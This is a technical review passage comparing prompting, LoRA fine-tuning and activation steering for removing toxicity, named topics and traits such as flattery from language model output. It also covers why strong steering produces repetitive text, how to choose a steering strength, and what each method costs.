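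Image generators show the same problem more clearly. Rodríguez and colleagues cite earlier work in which image generators often drew a pink elephant after being told not to. In their own tests, Linear AcT removed the elephant and kept most of the rest of the picture. But image generators process text differently from chat models, so the example shows only that the effect can occur.

### Was fine-tuning at a disadvantage?

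The 455 fine-tuning pairs cover a small range of provocations, and the test prompts came from a different collection. A model could learn to respond civilly to openings like those in RealToxicityPrompts without learning to do so for prompts designed to elicit abuse. Steering used training texts from the same source, but it doesn't depend on matching particular prompts to replies.

Macocco and colleagues didn't test fine-tuning with more pairs, or test it separately on unseen openings from RealToxicityPrompts, so it is unclear how much this contributed. They also chose the learning rate and the LoRA rank using concepts such as carrots. The best settings for removal could differ, since the model has to learn a new response to hostile text instead of a topic to mention everywhere.

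### Does removal need less precision?

Removal also avoids a weakness of steering. A fixed vector can't show the model where a concept would fit, but to avoid an insult, the model only has to write something else. A rough push away from toxic text might be enough, even if an equally rough push towards carrots would produce a bad story.

The plain average shift fits this explanation, because it reduced toxicity about as well as Linear AcT, which also matches the spread of the activations. But a rough shift could also lower toxicity by damaging the text, which would make the high removal scores misleading.

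One experiment suggests that damage to the model doesn't fully explain the drop in toxicity. Suau and colleagues weakened randomly chosen neurons in MPT-7B, and perplexity rose while toxicity hardly changed. Setting more than about 2,000 toxicity-related neurons to zero raised perplexity and eventually toxicity as well. It would still be worth repeating this test with ITI, CAA and Linear AcT, and rating the fluency of the results.

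### Promoting helpful units and suppressing harmful ones

*Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (Feng, Li and colleagues, February 2026) introduced AUSteer, which changes at most 100 numbers in a model's activations. It looks for numbers that are consistently higher or lower for good answers than for bad ones. Feng and colleagues found that promoting the useful numbers consistently worked better than suppressing the unhelpful ones.

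Most of their tests use commonsense and mathematics questions, which have one right answer to promote, whereas toxicity removal has no single right answer. If the answer to a yes-or-no question is "yes", raising the probability of "yes" helps directly, but suppressing a number that favours an irrelevant word may just make another irrelevant word more likely.

Promoting numbers inside a model can remove a concept from its output as well as add one. One way to remove toxicity is to promote numbers that are higher on clean text, so Feng and colleagues' finding could help with removal too. In their tests on Qwen3-8B, AUSteer scored 81.7 for detoxification, compared with 76.2 for CAA and 75.2 for ITI. Human raters also rated the quality of AUSteer's text slightly higher than that of text from SADI, another steering method (4.3 against 4.1 out of 5). However, Feng and colleagues included neither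 prompting nor fine-tuning, so their results don't show which of the three approaches removes toxicity best.

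## Removing a named topic or a trait

Removing a named topic is harder than detoxification, which has the same target in every conversation and allows almost any civil text. If a company's chatbot must not discuss a competitor, for example, the forbidden topic is specific to that company, users may ask about it directly, and the chatbot still has to give a useful answer. Removing a trait is similar, because a model that avoids flattery by declining to comment on anyone's work hasn't improved.

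An instruction to avoid a topic, such as American universities, also has to name it, whereas an instruction to avoid toxic text can simply ask for civil text. If naming something makes a model more likely to bring it up, the effect should be clearest in topic removal.

### The Pink Elephants study

Castricato, Lile and colleagues (2024), in *Suppressing Pink Elephants with Direct Principle Feedback*, studied chatbots that have to avoid one subject and discuss a similar one instead. In their main example, a chatbot advises British students about British universities and must not bring up American ones. They call the forbidden subject the Pink Elephant and its replacement the Grey Elephant.

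The researchers first had GPT-4 list about 2,500 pairs of similar subjects, such as Nike and Adidas. A second model then wrote conversations that start with the permitted subject and end with the chatbot mentioning the forbidden one. The same model criticised the chatbot's last reply and rewrote it without the forbidden subject. This produced 162,000 conversations, each with a bad final reply and a corrected one.

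Castricato and colleagues trained two chat models on these pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO). Unlike the ordinary fine-tuning loss, DPO also penalises the bad replies.

The instruction named the forbidden subject in both training and testing, and the test used pairs of subjects that were not in the training data. The models thus learned to obey "do not talk about X" for any X, so the fine-tuning makes prompting work better but does not replace it. The table shows how often each model mentioned the forbidden subject.

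| Model | No instruction | Told to avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenHermes-7B | 33% | 36% |
| OpenHermes-7B, after DPO | 34% | 17% |
| OpenHermes-13B | 34% | 34% |
| OpenHermes-13B, after DPO | 34% | 15% |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | 33% | 25% |
| GPT-4 | 33% | 13% |

The instruction did not help the original OpenHermes models, and the smaller one mentioned the subject slightly more often when told not to. After training, both came close to GPT-4. Their general ability barely changed. On MT-Bench, a test of conversation scored out of 10, the smaller model went from 5.19 to 5.28 and the larger one from 6.28 to 6.09.

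GPT-4 judged the replies. On a sample of 200, it agreed with one human annotator 98.5% of the time and with another 94.5% of the time. Its task was to find any direct or indirect mention of the subject, so it may have counted polite refusals such as "I can't answer questions about American universities" as failures, which would raise every model's failure rate.

The study didn't test any steering method. It also didn't test ordinary fine-tuning on the corrected replies, because Castricato and colleagues thought their data unsuitable for it. So the results show that preference training works, but not that it works better than the alternatives.

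### "Do not mention X" on newer models

Newer models follow such instructions more reliably, at least when they have room to rephrase. In *Don't Say It!*, Candussio, Padovani and colleagues (2026) had models play Taboo, in which a player describes a word without using five related words printed on a card. They used 194 Italian cards and also told the models to avoid words with the same root.

Gemma-3-4b-it followed the rules on 34.0% of the cards when the prompt didn't mention the forbidden words, and on 91.2% when it was told to avoid them. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b followed the rules on 97.4% with reasoning on, but only 72.2% with it off, presumably because reasoning lets a model draft a description and check it against the list of forbidden words.

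The instruction is less reliable when the forbidden word is the obvious answer. Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct 2,500 questions with one-word answers, such as the capital of France, and told it not to use the expected word. If $P_0$ is the probability that the model would give this word without the ban, the chance that it gives the word anyway is roughly

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\,2.95 - 2.76 P_0}}$$

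This is about 5% for a word the model would almost never have used, 17% when $P_0$ is 0.5, and 45% when the model would otherwise have been certain to use it. Individual questions vary widely around this curve. The test is also unusually hard because a question about the capital of France has no other good one-word answer, whereas a chatbot that writes whole paragraphs can usually talk about something else.

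Rana's data also show that naming a word in an instruction to avoid it can make the word more likely. The instruction raised the word's probability in 27% of the cases where the model went on to use it, and in 13% of the cases where it didn't. In most failures, however, the instruction lowered the probability too little or had no effect.

The average effect depends on how likely the word was to begin with ($P_0$). Where $P_0$ was at least 0.8, the instruction cut the word's probability by about 0.56, judging by the group averages. Where $P_0$ was below 0.2, the reductions and increases almost cancelled out. Telling a model not to mention something it was unlikely to mention anyway may therefore have little benefit and some risk.

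Mann, Saxena and colleagues (2025) make stronger claims about backfiring in *Don't Think of the White Bear*. They gave nine open models the instruction "do not mention X", followed by up to 1,024 tokens of other text, and then measured the probability of X. In most of the models, X was more probable soon after the instruction than after the longest texts.

But a model may be more likely to use any word it has just read, whether or not the word came with a ban. This comparison can't separate that effect from the effect of the ban itself. Mann and colleagues also measured probabilities instead of written answers, and several of their models were small or old, including the smallest GPT-2. Only gpt-oss-20b, the model that did so well at Taboo when it could reason, showed little or no rebound.

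In practice, a ban on one topic is usually one rule among many, and models get worse at following each rule as the number of rules grows. Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, tested 15 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude 4.7 Opus, on up to 12 rules at a time. The 36 kinds of rule included forbidden words, a set number of paragraphs and a set length for every word.

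With eight rules, the models followed each one about 41% of the time on average, but followed all eight only 5.7% of the time. GPT-5.5 did best, but even it followed every rule less than half the time once there were seven. These averages cover all kinds of rules. Rules about wording held up better than rules about structure, so models may follow a rule against mentioning a topic more often than the averages suggest.

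### Steering away from a topic

Wu and colleagues made the most direct comparison of prompting and steering on this task in the paper that introduced RePS, a training loss that rewards a vector for making one answer more likely than another. They took vectors trained to add *AXBENCH* concepts and applied them with a negative strength to remove those concepts. A language model rewrote the test requests to elicit the concept. For the prompting baseline, GPT-4o mini wrote an instruction to avoid the concept.

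The measure is the *AXBENCH* overall score with the concept rating reversed. If the judge rates the concept at $C$, the score is the harmonic mean of $2 - C$ and the instruction and fluency ratings. A relevant, fluent answer without the concept scores 2, while gibberish without it scores 0. This avoids the main weakness of Macocco and colleagues' toxicity comparison, in which broken text could get full marks.

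The table shows the scores for prompting, for a vector trained with the ordinary text-prediction loss, and for one trained with RePS.

| Model and layer | Prompting | Text-prediction vector | RePS vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 10 | 1.397 | 1.211 | 1.205 |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 20 | 1.396 | 0.936 | 0.929 |
| Gemma-2-9B, layer 20 | 1.447 | 1.154 | 1.100 |
| Gemma-2-9B, layer 31 | 1.431 | 0.862 | 0.834 |
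| Gemma-3-12B, layer 22 | 1.297 | 0.912 | 1.035 |
| Gemma-3-27B, layer 24 | 1.258 | 0.940 | 1.031 |

Prompting did best in all six tests. The choice of layer also made a large difference, with the earlier layer scoring about 0.27 higher in both Gemma-2 models. The Gemma-3 scores aren't directly comparable with the others, because Wu and colleagues tested those models on only 100 concepts and let them write up to 768 tokens instead of 128. A concept is more likely to appear in a longer answer, which might explain why prompting scored lower on the Gemma-3 models.

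RePS includes a term that trains the vector for removal, while the text-prediction loss doesn't. This term made no visible difference on the Gemma-2 models, although RePS did better on the larger Gemma-3 models. One possible reason for the lack of difference on Gemma-2 is that RePS removes a concept in training by projecting its direction out, but in the test Wu and colleagues subtracted a multiple of the vector, which can overshoot.

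The overall score can't show where the steered answers lost points. They may have kept the concept, or dropped it and become less relevant or fluent. Steering may remove the concept as completely as prompting does but damage the answer more.

When users tried to override the restriction, the trained vectors generally kept working better than the instructions did.

Candussio and colleagues tested a simpler kind of steering on the Taboo cards. For each forbidden word, they ran Gemma-3-4b-it on an Italian sentence meaning "The forbidden word is…" and picked the SAE feature most active on that word. They then averaged the directions of the selected features and steered the model away from that average at one layer. The prompt didn't mention the forbidden words.

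The steered model followed the rules on 55.7% of the cards, compared with 34.0% without steering and 91.2% with prompting. Blocking the words during generation worked best, with 96.4% when the program checked each finished word and 98.5% when it ruled out tokens in advance. Blocking suits a list of words better than a topic, because a model can discuss a topic in words that aren't on the list.

The weak result for steering isn't surprising, because Candussio and colleagues chose features by how strongly they responded to a word, and such features often have little effect on what the model writes. Taboo also requires the model to avoid particular words while still conveying the ideas around them, and steering along a direction for a whole concept is an imprecise way to do that.

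The steered descriptions did make the target word easier to guess. The target was among Gemma's ten most likely guesses for 21.1% of the steered descriptions, compared with 11.3% of the prompted ones. Candussio and colleagues suggest that steering preserves useful associations that the other methods lose. A simpler explanation is that many of the steered descriptions used forbidden words, which make the target much easier to guess.

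Newer work on trained vectors has mostly focused on adding concepts. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026), for example, doesn't test removal and notes that extending its method to removal would require training a separate steering strength.

### Dropping a trait

A trait such as flattery affects how a model answers many questions, so there is no list of words to block. *Persona Vectors* (Chen, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) introduces an automated way to find directions for traits, including evil, sycophancy and a tendency to make things up.

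The persona vector method starts with five instructions that encourage a trait and five that discourage it. Combining each instruction with 20 questions gives 100 prompts for the trait and 100 against it, and the model answers each prompt ten times. An LLM judge then removes answers that don't match their instruction or aren't coherent. The persona vector is the difference between the model's mean activations on the two sets of remaining answers. *Steer Like the LLM* uses the same procedure to produce its training data.

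One way to use the vector is to subtract it while the model generates text. In Panickssery and colleagues' experiments, this made Llama 2 stop praising a diet of desserts. Subtraction can weaken a trait that the model already has, but it also changes the activations when flattery isn't relevant, such as when the user asks for the boiling point of water.

The other way is to prevent the model from learning the trait. Suppose a company fine-tunes a model on useful conversations that also contain a lot of flattery. Chen and colleagues' method is to add the sycophancy vector during this training and remove it afterwards. Adding the unwanted trait during training can keep the model from learning it because of how the fine-tuning loss works.

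Flattering words that the model gives a low probability add a lot to the loss, so training normally changes the weights to make them more likely. If the vector has already raised their probability, they add less to the loss, and training should change the weights less. When the vector is removed after training, the model should be less flattering than it would have been after ordinary fine-tuning.

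Chen and colleagues found that subtracting the vector during generation and steering during fine-tuning both reduced the unwanted traits. Stronger subtraction lowered the models' scores on the MMLU knowledge test, while steering during fine-tuning preserved general ability better. This difference is plausible because a model steered only during fine-tuning is not steered when people use it.

However, the two approaches solve different problems. Steering during fine-tuning prevents the new data from introducing a trait, but it requires control of the training. It doesn't directly help someone who downloads a finished model and finds it too flattering.

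Neither approach shows whether steering works better than an instruction such as "give honest criticism and don't flatter". *Steer Like the LLM* compares steering with prompting on these traits, but only for adding them. A single-layer difference-in-means vector scored far below prompting when its text had to be as coherent. When the researchers let coherence fall to 80 out of 100, the vector's average trait score rose from about 30 to 46 on the smaller Llama model and from 35 to 75 on Qwen2.5-7B. The vectors clearly affect the traits, but stronger effects make the text less coherent.

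### Avoiding a topic without forgetting it

A model that doesn't mention American universities may still contain all the information it learned about them. That is fine for many purposes. For example, a company that doesn't want its chatbot to discuss a competitor only cares about the output. But someone who wants a model to be unable to reveal a person's private details needs to remove the information itself, which researchers call unlearning.

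In the Pink Elephants experiments, models instructed to avoid a subject mentioned it about half as often after DPO as before. Without that instruction, they mentioned it 34% of the time, about as often as before DPO. DPO trained the models to omit a subject when instructed to, and there is no sign that it removed any information about the subject.

Steering during generation is as easy to reverse as an instruction. It doesn't change the weights, so switching it off restores everything the model could do before. This applies to the RePS vectors, the SAE features in the Taboo experiment and the subtraction of persona vectors.

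The concept may remain detectable in the model's activations while the output avoids it. *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (2026) examines how well a concept can be recovered from those activations. Recovery was best when the prompt mentioned the concept, somewhat worse when the prompt told the model to suppress it, and far worse when the concept was absent. Banning a concept thus didn't generally make it more prominent than mentioning it did, except in a few attention heads.

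Steering a model during fine-tuning does affect what the weights learn, but it aims to stop the model from acquiring a trait, and a low trait score afterwards isn't evidence that the model has lost any knowledge. Jørgensen and Hansen cite several attempts to use SAEs for unlearning. To show that unlearning has worked, researchers have to try to recover the knowledge, for instance with indirect questions or further training, rather than only count mentions of the topic.

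### Whether steering's advantage carries over

Prompting removed named topics more effectively than steering in both direct comparisons, by a moderate margin over trained vectors and a large one over SAE features. Steering's advantage on toxicity did not extend to named topics in these experiments.

Steering was not generally better at removing concepts than at adding them. Across the four Gemma-2 tests, prompting's average lead over a RePS vector was 0.17 points for adding concepts and 0.40 for removing them. On the two Gemma-3 models, the average leads were 0.27 for adding and 0.24 for removing. The adding and removing scores measure different things, so the exact sizes of the leads mean little, but the reversal that Macocco and colleagues found for toxicity does not appear here.

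Different scoring could explain much of this. Wu and colleagues penalised irrelevant and broken answers, while the toxicity experiment did not. The prompts also differed. Wu and colleagues used a separate instruction for each concept, written by GPT-4o mini, whereas Macocco and colleagues drew theirs at random from a short list of general instructions.

The steering methods were different too. None of these studies tested ITI, CAA or Linear AcT, the three methods that did well on toxicity, on a named topic. Running them on the RePS removal test would show whether the method or the task is responsible for the difference in results. For traits such as flattery, the question is still open. Answering it would require comparing the effect of subtracting a persona vector with that of telling the model not to flatter.

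## Why strong steering makes text repetitive, and how to limit it

Steering often works less well than prompting because the text gets worse as the concept gets stronger. In the worst case, the output turns into a loop. SmolLM3-3B, for example, repeated "If you are a carrot, then you are a carrot" when Macocco and colleagues steered it with Linear AcT. Their fine-tuned Qwen3-0.6B wrote a myth about a carrot with "its deep orange skin hidden beneath a secret tapestry of nutrient", which is overwritten but recognisably the start of a story.

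The carrot loop fits a wider pattern. Across the injection experiments, outputs for the same concept resembled one another more as the concept score rose. Texts about carrots are bound to have a lot in common, but higher concept scores also went with a less normal mix of nouns, verbs and other parts of speech. Macocco and colleagues attribute both patterns partly to outputs that just repeat the concept's name.

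### How a loop can start

Most steering methods add the same vector at every token, so they make the concept's words more likely at every step, including where the grammar needs a different word. Suppose an unsteered model gives "carrot" a probability of 5% after "The farmer pulled up a" and 0.01% after "She walked to the". Steering that multiplies the odds of "carrot" by 55 raises these probabilities to 74% and about 0.5%. The word then appears where it fits and almost nowhere else. Doubling the steering strength squares the multiplier, to about 3,000, and the probabilities become 99% and 23%, so the model often writes "carrot" where it doesn't fit.

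A vector added in a middle layer doesn't change the odds this evenly, because later layers transform it. However, Feng and colleagues measured a similar effect in Llama-2-7B-Chat. They steered single numbers in the output of one attention head, increasing the strength from 10 to 100,000. As the strength rose, the probabilities for the next token settled into a fixed pattern, and steering different numbers led to different patterns. These strengths are far beyond practical use, so the experiment shows the eventual effect of increasing the strength, but not how much strength is needed to produce it.

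The normalisation layers help explain why the context stops mattering. They rescale the residual stream to a standard length before each later operation uses it. If $h$ is the original activation and $v$ the steering vector, the next operation receives roughly

$$\frac{h + \alpha v}{\lVert h + \alpha v \rVert}$$

which approaches the direction of $v$ as $\alpha$ grows, whatever $h$ was. Take two contexts with activations $(3, 4)$ and $(-3, 4)$. Rescaled to length 1, they are $(0.6, 0.8)$ and $(-0.6, 0.8)$, which are easy to tell apart. Adding 50 to the first number gives $(53, 4)$ and $(47, 4)$, and both come to about $(1.00, 0.08)$ after rescaling. The rest of the model then has almost the same input in both contexts and tends to produce the same words.

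Once "carrot" has appeared a few times, the text itself probably makes the word more likely, because in ordinary writing a word that has just occurred is likely to occur again. The evidence for this step is indirect. Repetitive text has low perplexity even for an unsteered model. Macocco and colleagues also cite two papers from 2020 that trace repetitive text to the standard training objective, so a model can repeat itself without any steering.

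It is unclear how much of a loop comes from the steering vector and how much from the text already generated. One test would be to steer only the first 20 tokens and then turn steering off. If the model kept repeating itself, the context alone would be enough to sustain the loop.

Strong steering may also push activations outside the range the model encountered in training, which its later layers haven't learned to handle. Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2025), in *Beyond Multiple Choice*, attribute the damage they saw in steered summaries to this, but they inferred it from the text without measuring the activations.

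Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering at the Source*, steered two instruction-tuned models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, towards and away from six personas, including evil, humorous and chronically helpless ones. Amplifying a persona made the text incoherent at lower strengths, and more abruptly, than suppressing it did. This fits the explanation above, since a chat model rarely writes as an evil character, so amplification takes it far from its usual output, while suppression mostly leads back to it. But the finding is about the text, and the link to unfamiliar activations remains a conjecture.

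### How the scores change with strength

Wu and colleagues plotted the concept and instruction scores in *AXBENCH* as they raised the steering factor. The instruction score fell steadily for every method. The concept score rose and then fell when they steered the earlier layer of each model, but mostly kept rising when they steered the later layer.

One plausible reason is that steering applied at an early layer passes through many more operations, and if it is too strong, they turn it into noise that no longer expresses the concept. Steering near the last layer affects word choice more directly. The judge is also instructed to rate the concept "without regard for grammar or logical coherence", so a string of broken phrases about music and friends can keep a good concept score even after the text has become useless.

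According to Wu and colleagues, an earlier study also found that larger steering vectors harm a model's capabilities. In that 2024 study at Anthropic, Durmus and colleagues used feature steering to try to reduce social bias.

Three published answers show how narrow the useful range of steering strengths can be. In each, Gemma-2-9B is asked to explain natural selection while ReFT-r1, the trained single-vector method, steers it toward the concept of enjoyable experiences.

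| Steering factor | What the model wrote |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | A comparison with a playground, then an ordinary explanation of variation within a species |
| 1.0 | A meadow of colourful birds whose calls bring joy, with a loose connection to evolution |
| 1.2 | A picnic with laughter, music and friends, and nothing about species |

The first answer is missing the concept and the last is missing the subject, although its factor is only 20% higher than that of the second. (The ratings printed for the last answer are identical to those for the first and contradict its caption, "fluent but irrelevant", so they are probably a copying error.)

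The picnic answer also fails differently from the carrot loop. Its sentences are mostly grammatical, and it hardly repeats itself. ReFT-r1's training rewards vectors that make whole example answers more likely, which may be why its output drifts off the subject before the language breaks down.

### Steered summaries

Summaries are a useful test of steering because a reader can compare them with the original text. Braun and colleagues used difference-in-means vectors to change the topic, sentiment, toxicity or reading level of summaries of chats, news stories and scientific papers. They tested 13 Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 models with 0.6 to 70 billion weights.

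As the strength passed about 2, the models first invented facts that suited the vector, and at still higher strengths they repeated words associated with it. Small models sometimes showed these problems at lower strengths. For example, one news story was about Finnair, which had faced criticism for its statements about flying over Ukraine. When steered towards positive sentiment at a strength of 1.5, the 1-billion-weight Llama wrote that people had praised the airline for reassuring its passengers. It also called two separate things "a great relief for passengers".

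The next table shows how quality changed in summaries steered towards simpler language (positive strengths) or more complex language (negative strengths). GPT-5 mini rated 250 summaries from 0 to 1 for simplicity, fluency and faithfulness to the article. The last column is the share of two-word sequences in a summary that are distinct.

| Strength | Simplicity | Fluency | Faithfulness | Different word pairs |
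|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.68 | 0.60 |
| −1 | 0.17 | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.86 |
| −0.5 | 0.41 | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| 0.5 | 0.94 | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.88 |
| 1 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.84 |
| 1.5 | 0.94 | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.45 | 0.69 | 0.53 |
| 5 | 0.53 | 0.27 | 0.37 | 0.44 |

At least for reading level, the worst damage to fluency comes from raising the strength after steering has already had most of its effect. A strength of 0.5 gives the full gain in simplicity with almost no loss of fluency, and raising it to 1.5 adds no simplicity and lowers fluency by 0.30. For complex language, most of the change comes by −1, and going on to −2 removes more than half of the fluency.

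Toxicity was much harder to add. Summary quality fell substantially above a strength of 1, but the 8-billion-weight Llama wrote almost nothing toxic until the strength reached 2, and by then it often repeated the same toxic words in a loop. Braun and colleagues attribute the difficulty to safety training. If a vector has to overcome a strong tendency in the model, there may be no strength at which it works and the text stays readable.

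Braun and colleagues also compared steering with short additions to the request, such as "emphasizing positive outcomes and optimistic viewpoints". Prompting had a negligible effect on quality. On the smallest Llama, it raised the average sentiment of news summaries from −0.08 to 0.27, on a scale from −1 to 1. Steering reached 0.20 at strength 1 and 0.79 at strength 2. They conclude that steering gives stronger control over small models, but for positive sentiment it does so only at about the strength where quality starts to drop. On larger models, the two methods had similar effects. Larger models also stayed coherent at steering strengths that made smaller ones incoherent.

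### Using less strength

The simplest remedy is to steer less, and to choose the strength separately for each concept. *AXBENCH* chose a separate strength for each concept with every steering method, so its low scores already include the benefit. Its results don't show how much worse a single shared strength would have been.

Steering needs less strength when combined with a prompt. On Gemma 3 12B, a strength of 0.5 with a matching prompt shifted sentiment by about 0.5 in either direction, while steering alone needed a strength of about 1.5 for a similar shift. Braun and colleagues found that the combination gave the best balance of control and quality at moderate strengths. Above a strength of 1, adding a topic prompt to topic steering damaged one Qwen model's summaries more than steering alone did.

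Lowering the probability of words that have already appeared is a less satisfactory remedy. It can break up a loop, but the steering is still too strong, so the model switches to other words that fit the vector. Wu and colleagues noticed that perplexity rose more sharply with such a penalty. Macocco and colleagues suggest adding the type-token ratio, the share of different words in a text, to the objective when fitting a steering method. They haven't tested this, and a method that optimised the ratio might produce text that is varied but meaningless.

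### Steering fewer parts of the model

Izawa and colleagues suspect that much of the damage comes from steering the residual stream. The stream contains the combined output of all earlier layers, so a difference in means computed there includes much that is unrelated to the persona, and strong steering amplifies that too. They therefore looked for the place where the persona first appears.

To find it, they computed a persona vector at the input and output of every attention operation and every small network in the model. In the residual stream, the vector's direction changed sharply after one attention layer (layer 20 in Qwen and layer 14 in Llama) and then stayed almost constant. They then scored each attention head in that layer by how much it contributed to the persona vector:

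$$s_i = \big(f(o_i)\,W_i\big) \cdot f(\text{attention output})$$

Here $o_i$ is the output of head $i$, $W_i$ is the matrix that converts it to the size of the residual stream, and $f$ takes the difference in means between answers with and without the persona. A head gets a high score if its contribution is large and points the same way as the total.

In each model, three attention heads stood out for every persona. Steering only these heads still produced the persona, and the text was more coherent than with residual-stream steering that expressed the persona equally strongly, so the improvement didn't come just from a weaker persona. This doesn't prove that noise in the residual stream caused the original damage. The method also may not work for topics, because these heads mainly affect style and have little influence on factual content. A carrot vector might need different heads, or might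 not depend on any small set of heads.

Feng and colleagues went further and steered single numbers within an attention head. On yes-or-no questions from a dataset called BoolQ, Llama-2-7B-Chat answered 70.5% correctly without steering and 73.7% when they steered a whole head with SADI, the better of two existing methods. Steering just one of the head's 128 numbers gave 74.5%. Steering some of the others lowered accuracy, so steering the whole head mixes helpful and harmful changes. However, 74.5% is one of the better results from about 32 numbers they tried, so it probably overstates the benefit somewhat, and accuracy on one-word answers doesn't measure repetition in longer texts.

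The shift adapter's jointly trained vectors worked well at every layer, so steering in fewer places isn't always better. Restricting the intervention seems most useful for vectors computed from averages.

### Varying the push

Another approach is to stop steering where the text already expresses the concept. Braun and colleagues tested this by measuring where each activation fell on the line between the average negative example (0) and the average positive example (1). If the activation was already beyond 1, they did not steer that token.

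Skipping tokens reduced the damage but also weakened the control. For sentiment in news summaries by a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model, measured degradation fell by 0.05 and the effect on sentiment shrank by 0.12. Using a lower constant strength also improves quality but weakens the effect, and the paper doesn't show that skipping tokens gives a better tradeoff.

Feng and colleagues make the size of the change depend on the activation itself. For each number $x_i$ that they steer,

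$$\hat{x}_i = x_i + \gamma_i x_i$$

where $\gamma_i$ is larger for numbers that separate good examples from bad ones more consistently. With $\gamma_i = 2$, a value of 0.1 becomes 0.3 and a value of 3 becomes 9. The change is therefore small at tokens where the number is almost inactive, whereas a fixed vector would push just as hard there. Prompt steering replacement, which imitates a prompt's effect, uses a trained detector for the same purpose.

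The steering direction can also vary, as in the clustering method of Wang and colleagues. One version picks the direction closest to the activation's own, to preserve as much of the original meaning as possible. On TruthfulQA, the method improved on the best fixed direction by an average of 9.9% across six models. The score multiplies truthfulness by informativeness, so that a model can't score well by answering "I don't know" to everything, but it doesn't measure fluency.

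A system could also check whether steering is damaging the answer and weaken the steering if so. Macocco and colleagues cite Kang and Kim (2026) among those who have seen steered models repeat themselves. Kang and Kim take this approach, which they call dynamic rejection. It is appealing because it responds to the output, while the other adaptive methods use only activations. But the check must distinguish damage from the intended effect. Concept injection is meant to produce unexpected mentions of, say, carrots, so a check that rejects everything unlikely would undo the steering.

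### Finding a workable strength

The useful range differs between concepts, models and methods, so anyone who steers a model has to measure it. The following routine catches most of the failures described here.

1. Generate answers to the same varied requests at ten or more strengths, including zero, and with a plain prompt for comparison. Strengths from one method are no guide to another. In *AXBENCH*, a supervised steering vector produced gibberish at a factor of 0.2, while an SAE feature still gave readable text at 4.0.
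2. Plot the concept score against fluency, with one point for each strength, and do the same for the instruction score. The best candidates lie just before fluency starts to drop. If the prompted answers score higher on both measures than every steered point, changing the strength won't help.
3. Compare the type-token ratio with that of unsteered answers of similar length. A sudden fall usually means repetition, but a small one can be harmless. In the summaries, the share of different word pairs fell from 0.93 to 0.88 at a strength of 0.5 without any loss of fluency, probably because simple language reuses common words.
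4. Read at least 20 answers at the chosen strength and at the next one up. This is the only step that reliably catches invented facts, such as the praise for Finnair, because they can appear in fluent and varied text.
5. Test the chosen strength on new requests.

Standard benchmarks are a poor way to detect incoherent text. When Izawa and colleagues steered their models, scores on the MMLU knowledge test changed by at most 0.5% for every persona except hallucination, even at strengths that made the text incoherent. Scores on an instruction-following test did fall, but only after coherence had collapsed.

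### What prompting and fine-tuning cost in naturalness

Prompting and fine-tuning rarely cause loops, but they can make text unnatural in other ways. Macocco and colleagues' fine-tuned models copied the ornate style of their training sentences. This doesn't lower the fluency score, because ornate sentences are still grammatical, but it would be a serious fault for a company that wants plain product descriptions.

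Some of the clumsiness in *AXBENCH*'s steered and fine-tuned outputs may also come from the training data. Wu and colleagues told GPT-4o mini to relate each example answer to the concept "even if the overall meaning is not fully coherent". Fine-tuning on such answers teaches a model to force the concept in, and the steering vectors are trained on the same awkward answers.

Prompts can also force a concept into an answer, as when the *AXBENCH* instruction led a model to compare natural selection to a sculptor at work. If the prompt asked the model to mention the concept only where it fits, the answers would probably read better, but more of them would leave the concept out.

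An unwanted style from fine-tuning or a forced mention from prompting is easier to correct than a loop from steering, because the user can rewrite the training examples or reword the prompt. A steering vector has no wording to edit, so the user can only change its strength, where it acts or the data used to make it, and then generate the text again to check the result.

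## Choosing a method: cost, access and reliability

Access to the model often limits the choice of method before anyone compares output quality. Anyone who can send text to a model can prompt it. Fine-tuning requires the weights, or a provider that runs training jobs for its customers. Steering requires changing activations during generation, which usually means running an open model on one's own hardware.

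| | Prompting | LoRA | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Text input | Weights, or a provider's training service | Activations during generation |
| Data | None, or a few examples | Texts that show the wanted output | Texts with and without the concept, or example answers for trained vectors |
| Work before use | Writing and testing instructions | Training and tuning | Building the vector, usually also a search for its strength |
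| Extra input tokens per request | The whole instruction | None | None |
| Extra delay | Time to process the instruction | None once merged into the weights | Little arithmetic, but it depends on the software |
| Switching off | Delete the instruction | Remove the adapter | Stop changing the activations |
| Several concepts | Write several instructions | Usually train again | Add the vectors and retest |

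The steering methods that need the least data aren't always the most useful. Yang and colleagues trained each method on subsets of the data and measured how much of its full effect remained. On Gemma-2-9B, DiffMean and HyperSteer kept a relatively large share with only a few examples, while LoRA, ReFT-r1 and prompt steering replacement (PSR) at every layer needed more. But DiffMean's effect is small even with all the data.

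Steering adds very little arithmetic. In a model as wide as the largest GPT-3, adding a vector takes 12,288 additions per token at each steered layer, while multiplying by one full-width square matrix takes about 151 million multiplications. The software is more likely to cause delays, because steering still relies on custom code and manual tuning, as Ostermann and colleagues point out, and its tools are less mature than the standard LoRA libraries.

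### What a million requests cost

Adding a 50-token instruction to a million requests adds 50 million input tokens. This costs $10 at an assumed price of $0.20 per million tokens, or $100 at $2. Adding worked examples that bring the instruction to 500 tokens would make it ten times as expensive. Some servers store the processed instruction and reuse it, which can remove much of this cost.

Training data costs far less. Wu and colleagues paid less than $0.00006 per generated example in *AXBENCH*, so the 144 examples for a concept cost at most about $0.0086. The actual cost is lower, because the target model wrote the 72 examples that lack the concept, and all the concepts share them.

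Training on a token takes roughly three times as much compute as processing it in a prompt. Ten passes over 72 examples of 150 tokens each therefore take about as much compute as processing 324,000 input tokens. The 50-token instruction adds that many tokens over about 6,500 requests. Trying ten learning rates would raise this to about 65,000 requests, which is still a small part of the million requests.

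Finding a steering strength can cost more than the training data. *AXBENCH* generates 140 answers per concept for this search and the final test, and each answer gets three ratings. If a rating costs about as much as a training example, the 420 ratings cost about $0.025, or three times as much as the examples.

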